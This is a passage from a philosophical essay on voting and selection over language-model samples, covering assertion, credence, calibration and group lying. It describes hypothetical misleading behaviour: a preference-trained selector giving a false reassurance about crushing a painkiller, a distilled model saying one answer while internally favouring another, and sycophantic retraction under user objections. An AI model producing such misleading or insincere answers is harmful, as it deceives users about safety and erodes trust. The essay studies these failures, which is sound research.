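where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of trajectories that state the step and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of the premises in one argument $h$ for it. A step with no premises just gets $\alpha(c)$. The answer with the highest weight wins.

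This puts the method between voting on conclusions and voting on premises. In a simplified version of the deposit example, where each trajectory goes from premises to answer in a single step, "yes" has one supporter in three and premises that two in three accept, so its weight is 1/3 × 2/3. "No" has two supporters in three, but each of its reasons has only one in three, so its weight is 2/3 × 1/3. The two tie, and the method falls back on the majority vote. In the parking example, it returns "yes" and has to pick among three equally weak reasons.

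Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a plain vote over the same trajectories. It corrected the vote in 110 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 91. The benefit was clearer on tied votes, where it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice. On questions about stories, where correct trajectories tend to take different routes, it did no better than voting.

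Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, let votes move between groups of samples instead. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Their method gives part of each group's vote to the group's most common answer, and that part is larger when the eight samples agree more. It transfers the rest to groups with similar reasoning text. It then divides the transferred votes in the same way, until all the votes have settled on answers.

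On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, delegation scored 42.2% and a majority vote of the groups scored 40.7%. Delegation corrected a wrong majority answer on 366 questions and overturned a right one on 185.

On one philosophy question, ten groups backed the same wrong answer and six backed the right one. The average similarity of reasoning was 0.05 among the ten and 0.52 among the six, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The ten were closer on average to the six than to one another, so more than half of the votes they gave away went to the six. The right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

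Sakai and colleagues also worked out when a minority wins. If all groups on the same side behave alike, it happens when

$$n(r_{\text{maj}}\lambda_{\text{maj}} - r_{\text{min}}\lambda_{\text{min}}) > k - m$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, of which $k$ back the majority answer and $m$ the minority answer. For each side, $r$ is the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept, and $\lambda$ is the share of passed-on votes that goes to the other side. For the philosophy question, the formula's left side is about 5.4, more than the margin of 4. The formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of the questions where the groups weren't nearly unanimous.

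The philosophy question doesn't clearly show good reasons outweighing numbers, because Sakai and colleagues credit the overall gain to the measure of agreement within each group, not to the similarity of reasoning between groups. That measure can also fail. On an engineering question that split the groups seven to seven, the groups with the wrong answer had more internal agreement, and the wrong answer won. Similar reasoning can also be unsound, since six groups can share a mistake.

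Althoubi's results are a further reason for caution. Althoubi tested seven methods of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted votes rarely changed the answer, and when they did, they were right only 56% of the time. This may not conflict with the delegation result, because an improvement of 1.5 percentage points is easy to detect over 12,000 questions but amounts to about three more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

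So taking reasons into account seems to improve answers slightly at best, though it may help more when somebody has to justify an answer. In a tax law question from *Reasoning Consensus*, eight of twelve trajectories treated Alice as the taxpayer and so wrongly concluded that she wasn't related to Bob in the way the law required. The other four correctly identified her as the daughter of Bob's brother. Unlike a tally of 8 to 4, the merged reasoning shows the step where the two groups diverge, so a reader can check it.

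Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 volunteers to find the main step behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. The volunteers were as accurate with the merged reasoning as with a tally and all twelve trajectories, and they took a median of 3.4 minutes per question instead of 5.1. The number beside a step is still only a count of the trajectories that stated it, so it doesn't show whether the step is true.

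### The explanation the user reads

Most users will see an answer with an explanation, but never a graph or a tally. A vote selects an answer without producing an explanation, so the system has to get the explanation another way.

The system could show a trajectory from the winning side. The tenant might then read that the deposit isn't due because the flat was damaged. That accurately reports trajectory 2, but most trajectories include the finding that the flat was fine. If the system showed trajectory 3 instead, she would read that her notice was late. If she answers the objection she was given, she may reasonably think she has won the argument, although another trajectory also ends with the deposit not being due, for a reason she never saw.

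Another option is to give a new run the winning answer and ask it for an explanation. The new run may defend the answer well without being able to explain how the system reached it, which is a separate duty. For example, it might write that the notice was late and the flat damaged, a view found in none of the three trajectories. This could still be a good defence, just as a lawyer who takes over a case can defend her client's earlier claim with an argument nobody had thought of when he made it. But it wouldn't tell the tenant why the system answered no, because the new argument played no part in the vote.

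A system could also build an explanation from the steps that many trajectories share. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes one such method, which keeps widely shared steps and filters out rare ones on the assumption that most errors appear in only a few trajectories. This is sensible when trajectories make scattered mistakes in the same argument. In the parking example, a strict version would delete all three grounds and leave the unanimous conclusion without any supporting reasons.

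Selection and synthesis do better here. With a selector, the system displays the reasons that led the chosen trajectory to C, even if the selector picked it for its tone. A final run that works through the problem can give the reasons that led it to D. Either explanation can leave something out or include a false step, but it has the same source as the answer.

### The next turn

The tenant replies, "Why not? I gave notice on the first of the month." New runs generate the response. In many systems, their input includes the conversation so far but not the three trajectories, so it contains the answer "no" but not what led to it.

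If the new runs used only the original question, they would often fail to reproduce a narrow winner. Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After one vote of ten samples has returned A, a second vote of ten will return A again only about half the time.

The new runs also have the assistant's earlier statement of A in their context, though, which probably makes them more likely to repeat it. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* found that Qwen3-4B did less than half as well on AIME 2025 when its prompt contained wrong attempts. A system could therefore keep supporting A either because the model leans that way or because A is already in the conversation. The user can't tell which, and only the first would give her a further reason to believe A.

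To measure this directly, researchers could take close votes, sample many replies to the same follow-up question, and count how many defend the earlier answer, drop it, or defend it with reasons that the winning trajectories rejected. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports an experiment by Iwase and colleagues (2026) that comes fairly close. They cut reasoning texts short and had the model write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, texts that had led to a correct answer led back to the same answer more often than texts that had led to a wrong one. When they compared a correct and a wrong text for the same problem, the text that led back to its answer more consistently was the correct one 54% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

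This suggests that a model would be more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one after a follow-up. But the model in that experiment was continuing its own half-finished reasoning, and no one was objecting. Models trained to please people may change their answer when a user objects, whether or not she is right.

Retraction raises a different problem. Suppose the tenant shows that the damage in the photograph is only a shadow, and the new run replies, "You're right, the deposit is due." That seems to be a real retraction within her conversation. If the speaker was the conversation or the character in it, the speaker has done what it should.

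If the speaker was the model, it is much less clear that anything has been withdrawn. The weights haven't changed, and another tenant who uploads the same photograph will probably be told that she isn't owed her deposit. We wouldn't say a man had taken back a rumour if he apologised to one neighbour and then repeated it to the next. The company could retract the answer for everyone by correcting the system and writing to the people it misled, but it would first have to find out about the mistake.

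### Papers that no author can vouch for

People also make claims together that none of them could defend alone. The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg have written about large scientific collaborations, where no author can vouch for the whole paper. A result in particle physics may depend on detectors, software and statistics that different specialists understand. If an assertion required a single person who could answer every challenge to it, many of the best-supported claims in science would not count as anyone's assertion.

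Such a group can still meet its commitments. Someone who doubts the calibration can ask the people who did it, and the group can correct its own mistakes. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Its members kept looking for a fault, and in 2012 they found a badly connected cable and a problem with a clock, and corrected the result.

This helps the view that the whole system asserts, because it shows that the defence needn't come from one place. But a physics paper presents a single argument. The people who built the detector and the people who did the statistics are responsible for different parts of it, which are supposed to fit together. In a vote, each trajectory offers a complete argument, and those arguments may be incompatible. The parking trajectories are more like three papers that reach the same conclusion, each of which rejects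 the evidence in the other two.

Systems that delegate are more like a collaboration. If a subagent has read one set of release notes and remains available, the main agent can ask it about them. Even then, somebody has to notice when two reports conflict. OPERA's members wanted to know whether their result was right and kept checking it after they had announced it, whereas a counting rule involves no further checking once an answer has won.

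### What would decide between the views

The views make different predictions about what happens when a user challenges the answer.

| Candidate speaker | What we should expect if it is the speaker | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Runs defend A because they tend to reach it anyway | Runs defend an answer they would rarely reach just as firmly |
| The selector | A good objection to C lowers its score for C | The score depends on style and ignores the objection |
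| The final writer | Runs that can see the working behind D defend it better than runs that see only D | The working makes no difference |
| The whole system | Answers to connected questions fit together, or the system repairs them when they don't | Clashes like the one over the deposit persist |
| The company | It stands behind the answer or corrects it | It disowns mistakes and leaves them in place |
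| Nobody | Nothing in the system has anything at stake in the answer | Evidence that something does |

The most useful experiment would probably be to plant answers in a model's conversations. Researchers could choose questions on which the model strongly favours one answer, then start some conversations with that answer and others with a wrong one it almost never gives. Both would be presented as the assistant's own. A simulated user would then object, sometimes with a good argument and sometimes with a bad one.

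If the model defends its usual answer against bad objections but quickly gives up the planted one, its defence draws on something that existed before the conversation, which would support the view that the answer is the model's. If it defends both equally well, its defence relies on the written record, which better fits the view that the answer belongs to the conversation. If it gives up both whenever the user complains, it is hard to see what commitment the first answer involved.

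Researchers could run the same test on close votes, with A as the winner and B as the planted answer. If the system's defense of B is about as good as its defense of A, then winning by one vote made little difference to which answer the system could defend afterwards.

To test the whole system, one could put the connected questions to it in separate conversations, take a vote on each, and count how often the resulting answers contradict one another. The rate for single runs would serve as a comparison. A system that only votes cannot detect these contradictions. One that checked its answers against each other and revised them would do something no single trajectory does, so the case for calling it a speaker would be stronger.

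None of this would settle the dispute with those who think nobody is speaking. For Butlin and Viebahn, even a perfect defence and retraction aren't enough for assertion if losing credibility can't be bad for anything in the system. They could accept every result of the planted-answer experiment and say that it measured only how well the system imitates a speaker.

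## What the answer shows about what the system believes

A system could believe its answer even if nothing in it can assert anything, because a belief needs neither an audience nor a reputation to lose. Belief also looks easier to measure than assertion. If someone runs a model a hundred times and 40 runs end in A, it is natural to say that the model has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.4 in A.

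### Vote share as credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, imagine asking a model 100 times who directed the film *Fight Club*. If 95 replies name David Fincher, researchers would commonly say the model is about 95% confident that he did. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, they would put its confidence in Fincher at about 40%. Researchers also use stated confidence, where they ask the model how sure it is and take its reply, such as "75%", at face value. A third measure is token probability, where they ask the model whether it is true or false that Fincher directed the film and use the probability it gives to "True".

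Keeling and Street think researchers mean this talk of confidence literally, because many of them want models to be honest about how sure they are. Some worry that a model might produce sensible percentages just by imitating a sensible person, which assumes that the model has a real degree of confidence that could differ from those percentages. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, but they could also do this if the model only had desires about the statements and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the statements' truth.

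Even if models have credences, vote shares may not reveal them, because they depend on settings that the user chooses. The model gives each possible next token $k$ a score $x_k$, and the system turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose A, B and C are single tokens with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at temperature $T = 1$. A's probability is 90% at $T = 0.1$, 47% at $T = 0.5$ and 37% at $T = 2$. Nothing in the model has changed, so these can't all be its credence in A.

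The sampling method can also make the model look certain. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold $p$. With a threshold of 0.35, that set contains only A, so every run ends in A.

Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, and a threshold of 1, which keeps every token. These settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Many voting systems use other settings, including the original one that Wang and colleagues tested.

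This repair removes the distortion, but Keeling and Street point out that we still lack a positive reason to think the frequencies reveal credences. This is a serious gap, because how often a person gives an answer doesn't show how confident she is in it. The detective who named the butler while thinking him probably innocent would name him every time, and anyone who counted her answers would conclude that she was certain.

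A model's credence can't just be the token probability of "Yes", because the model can also agree by writing "yes", "sure" or "absolutely". Adding these probabilities together helps, but Keeling and Street ask what to do with a model that gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably". The probabilities can also change when someone rewords the question. Voting groups answers that mean the same thing, but rewording the question could still change each answer's share of the votes.

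### Why a model's frequencies might match its accuracy

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) supply part of the missing reason in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They studied when vote shares are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the top answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from base models, which have only learned to predict text. The less probability such a model gives to the text that comes next, the more training penalises it. Suppose that whenever the model's top answer has a 70% share, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its penalty by giving all versions of its top answer somewhat less probability in such cases. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty.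 They then assume that training finds the improvements that are easy for the model to learn.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give a particular answer. That is plausible when the question is about the capital of France, but not when it requires a long calculation. So they predicted that base models would be calibrated when giving short answers, and that reasoning before answering or training with rewards could worsen their calibration.

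More than 650 experiments, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, largely confirmed this. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that such training raised accuracy but made calibration worse. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, though it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

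The rationale is therefore weakest for the systems that use voting most, which reason at length and have usually been trained with rewards. For a base model that answers directly, the rationale explains why the shares are informative in a way the detective's answers are not. The model was trained to spread its probability in line with the evidence.

Calibration is still not belief, since a table of past rainfall can be well calibrated without believing anything. In another, more relevant experiment, they trained a small addition to each model to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. This suggests that those models carry some information about how their answers will be distributed before they write anything, which is closer to a credence than a tally is. But this information is about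 how likely the model is to say "Paris", and a model could have it without representing how likely "Paris" is to be true.

### Three measures that often disagree

If vote share, stated confidence and token probability all measured one underlying credence, they should roughly agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five small Qwen2.5 models, using a probe instead of token probabilities. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with either the probe or the agreement among samples (0.086, where 1 would be perfect). Different ways of asking for confidence also gave inconsistent results, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.25 among a number, a verbal rating and a decision to answer or pass. Stated confidence was at least 90% in most cases, but in about a quarter of those cases the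 models passed when a wrong answer would lose points.

The table compares the three measures on 842 questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and resolution is how well a measure separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, a mean squared error, reflects both, and a lower score is better.

| Measure | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
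|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error because, after rescaling, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. A forecaster who announced the average chance of rain every day would also have a low calibration error. Agreement among samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did.

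Agreement among a larger model's samples isn't necessarily a better sign that its answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computing course drew from three models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. The majority answer's share of the votes predicted whether it was right, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model agreed with itself most and had the lowest correlations. On GPQA's science questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller check on three Claude models found a similar pattern. The largest, Opus 4.7, agreed with itself most, but Sonnet 4.6 answered more accurately. The GPT-4.1 models don't reason at length by default, so the figures may not apply to models that do.

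Stated confidence may measure something other than belief. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes experiments in which a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". For the four models that didn't reason first, stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

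This fits the distinction between asserting and believing. Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, readily tells her class about evolution but doesn't believe it. If Kumaran is right, a model's stated confidence is more like Stella's readiness to speak, and its token probabilities are more like her private opinion. In one model, Gemma 4, changing the internal activity linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model declined to answer. The model therefore uses this internal state, as Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief, but seems to use it to decide what to put forward.

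*Oops, Wait* (2026), however, reports strong correlations between stated confidence and a measure based on token probabilities in reasoning models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies disagree about which measure is best, and shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. So the near-zero correlation that Ghosh and colleagues found may be partly due to the size of their models and the wording of their prompts.

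A model can also be confident in an answer that gets a low vote share. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that samples may differ because several answers are correct. Asked to name a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, a model might say Martin Perl half the time and Frederick Reines the other half. Both won it, and the model may be confident in both answers.

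### The jury theorem and shared mistakes

People often defend voting with Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions. An odd number of voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same chance of being right, which is more than one half. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

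Runs of one model are independent in the sense that no run has access to another's output. But the theorem also requires each run to be more likely right than wrong on the question at hand, and a model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 70 questions out of 100 and 20% of the time on the other 30, because it shares a common misconception about them. Its average accuracy is 69%. If 101 people each had an independent 69% chance of being right on every question, their majority would almost never be wrong, but the majority of 101 runs of this model will be wrong on about 30 of the 100 questions.

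Across questions, then, the runs' errors go together. A correlation $\rho$ describes how strongly, from 0 if one run's error says nothing about another's to 1 if runs on the same question are all right or all wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

By this measure, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters. In the misconception example, the correlation is about 0.48, so however many runs there are, they are equivalent to little more than two independent voters.

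Real correlations can be as high as that. Ding doesn't report a correlation, but the averages for the largest GPT-4.1 model on GPQA imply one of at least about 0.55, because its samples agreed closely even though about half of the majority answers were wrong. At that level, fifty runs are worth fewer than two independent voters.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) states its result in its title, and the judges are a panel of language models. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14, compared with about five expected from how often each model chose each letter. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would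 be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a fairly modest correlation of 0.2 in the factors behind their answers, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000.

When samples share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is true, but no weaker as evidence that the system believes it. If a friend says in fifty separate conversations that Sydney is the capital of Australia, we have good reason to think she believes it, even though it is false. In Ding's data, the largest GPT-4.1 model was asked a set of GPQA questions, and on 28% of them it gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who asked. Apart from a few questions with faulty answer keys, these answers seem to reflect settled false beliefs.

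A simple control makes that less certain. Ding reordered the four options in GPQA questions, and the largest model's majority stayed with the same option, wherever it appeared in the list, on only 56% of the questions. For the mini version the figure was 35%. If our friend named a different capital whenever someone rearranged the list of cities, we'd stop saying she believed it was Sydney. Fifty matching answers are good evidence of a belief only if the majority answer stays the same when someone changes irrelevant details.

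### One model, three apparent believers

Suppose the ten trajectories reflect the model exactly, so that its runs end in A 40% of the time and in B and C 30% each. The same model can be used in different systems. The table shows how often each system would give each answer if a user asked the question repeatedly.

| What the user questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, one run at a time | 40% | 30% | 30% |
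| A vote over 500 runs | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Best of ten, with a selector that ranks C first and A last | almost never | 3% | 97% |

Counting answers would give the model a credence of 0.4 in A, the voting system 0.99 in A, and the system with the selector 0.97 in C. The first number describes the model, and the other two describe how the rest of the system turns the model's uncertainty into a consistent reply, so the three are not competing measurements of the same thing.

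An interpretationist might accept the second figure, since the voting system nearly always answers A. But the same system may deny A if the user asks whether A is true, because most of the runs favour B or C. A person who was 99% sure of A wouldn't do that. The vote supports only the modest claim that the model leans towards A more than towards either B or C, not that anything in the system is nearly certain of A.

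Selecting C is evidence of a belief in C only if the selector is a model that judged C to be true, and then the belief is the selector's. The selection doesn't show that the model that produced the trajectories believes C, since most of its runs gave a different answer.

With synthesis, the model may have a very low credence in D given only the question, and a high one given the ten attempts as well. A juror's confidence in a defendant's guilt can change in the same way once she has heard the evidence. Anyone who attributes the belief in D to the model should specify that the model holds it after reading the attempts.

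The comparison with the juror holds only if the attempts influenced the final run as evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether models' confidence changes as it should when they read relevant information. It usually rose when they read a sound explanation. But when GPT-3.5 read misleading explanations of school mathematics problems, its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly in the same test, as it should have. Both models are old now, but researchers could apply the same check to synthesis by giving the final run ten attempts at some other problem. Its confidence in its answer shouldn't rise.

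### Whether a system can lie

A person who thinks there is a 40% chance that a shop is open is insincere if they tell a friend flatly that it is open. If vote shares are credences, a system that returns A after a 4–3–3 vote seems to be insincere in the same way on the model's behalf. But each of the four runs that wrote A may have been sure of it by the end of its reasoning. Every run can be sincere, and the mismatch between the flat answer and the 40% credence appears only when someone adds up the votes.

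A mismatch between what a group asserts and what it believes is not enough for a lie. On Lackey's definition, a group lies if it asserts something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska 2023) explains that being deceptive can consist in concealing information. For Lackey, a group believes something if a significant share of its operative members believe it and their grounds, taken together, are not incoherent. She wants to ensure that a tobacco company can't escape the charge of lying by having its directors, who all know that smoking causes cancer, formally vote to accept that it is safe.

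Suppose for now that the whole system asserts A and that each run believes its own conclusion. Six of the ten runs think A is false, three because they conclude B is true and three because they conclude C is. Because those grounds contradict each other, the system doesn't believe that A is false. No run tried to conceal anything either, so the vote for A is not a lie on this definition.

In a harder case, a user asks whether it is safe to crush a slow-release painkiller. Nine runs conclude that it isn't, all for the same good reason, and one misreads the question and concludes that it is. A selector trained on people's preferences picks the reassuring reply. By Lackey's test, the system believes that crushing the tablet is dangerous and has told the user the opposite, which would be a lie if it had intended to deceive.

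Hyska describes a similar case among people. A drug company's spokeswoman is asked without warning whether a pill that has been tampered with is safe. She guesses that the company thinks so and says yes. The board knows from confidential tests that the pill isn't safe, but learns of her statement only afterwards. Hyska adds an executive who kept the spokeswoman uninformed on purpose, so that nobody could say the company had intended to deceive. If that works, companies can easily avoid counting as liars. To rule this out, Lackey would need to say that a group can intend something that hardly any of its members know about. But she ties a group's beliefs to those of its members because nobody can believe something on another's behalf, and Hyska points out that nobody can intend something on another's behalf either.

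Some philosophers do allow such intentions, holding that a group intends something if one of its states responds to the group's beliefs and goals and produces its actions. The selector in the painkiller case doesn't seem to work this way. Someone who hides a pill's danger does so because she thinks the pill is dangerous, but the selector would still have picked the reassuring reply if the other nine runs had called the pill safe in the same discouraging tone. Its behavior is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

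So a composite system can mislead people without lying to them, and this is probably what usually happens when it misleads and no trajectory set out to deceive. But if an engineer chose the selector because it hides bad news, the intention to deceive is the engineer's. If the chatbot also speaks for a drug company, as an airline's chatbot speaks for the airline, the company may well have lied.

### Training the model on the system's answers

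Engineers also use a system's answers to train the model inside it. In 2022 Jiaxin Huang and colleagues had PaLM-540B answer each question many times and trained it on the reasoning texts that ended in the majority answer, without telling it which answers were correct. After this training, a single run did about as well on school mathematics as a majority vote had before. In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which applies a similar idea to the questions the model has to answer, rewarding each run that matches the majority. Engineers can also distil best-of-n by training a model until one run gives roughly what the selector would have picked from many.

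After enough training on majority answers, the model that was split 40–30–30 will answer A in nearly every run. A single run will then almost always give the same answer as the whole system, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model now believes A.

But lowering the temperature to 0.1 would also have raised A's share, to 90%, and nobody would say that this had changed what the model believes. Training that rewards agreement could have much the same effect, but it changes the weights, so Keeling and Street's neutral settings can't undo it. Where the majority was wrong, the training can make the mistake unanimous. It also removes the evidence of doubt that the split provided. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to preserve that evidence by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence based on the agreement among its samples. The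 planned experiment failed, and the success the paper reports came from a version devised afterwards.

Researchers can test whether training gave a model a new belief or only sharpened a habit. Suppose a model was asked when an obscure treaty was signed, and training on the majority answer raised "1652" from 40% of runs to nearly all of them. A model that believes this should also answer that the treaty was 48 years old in 1700, and that a duke who died in 1650 can't have signed it. Researchers could ask such questions before and after the training, and also put them to the untrained model at a low temperature. If the trained model does no better than the untrained one at that setting, the training has probably only sharpened what was already there. They could also fit a probe for truth on unrelated subjects before the training, then check whether its truth score for the statement about 1652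 is higher afterwards. These tests correspond to two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, coherence and working the same way across subjects.

The same tests could reveal a more troubling problem with distilled best-of-n, one closer to insincerity than anything in a plain vote. Suppose the selector chose C for its pleasant tone, and the trained model now answers C almost every time. If its replies to related questions still fit A, and the probe still indicates A, then the model has learned to say C while its other answers rely on A.

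There is a better case that the method in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* changes what the model believes, because it seems to respond more to the reasoning in the trajectories than to their conclusions. In one experiment, most of the eight trajectories for each problem were right, but the researchers swapped the final answers so that the most common one was wrong, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Methods that read the trajectories in the prompt lost as much as 64 percentage points on some benchmarks, while the test-time training method lost between 5 and 17. It also did about ten points better than a version that trained on each trajectory separately and then took a vote, so the model was apparently combining what it learned from them.

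Any belief this produces would last only until the next question, because the system trains its small addition afresh for each one. Researchers would have to ask about the duke and the year 1700 while the addition was still in place. If the model answered correctly, and couldn't do so without the addition, it would be reasonable to say that it believed the treaty dated from 1652.
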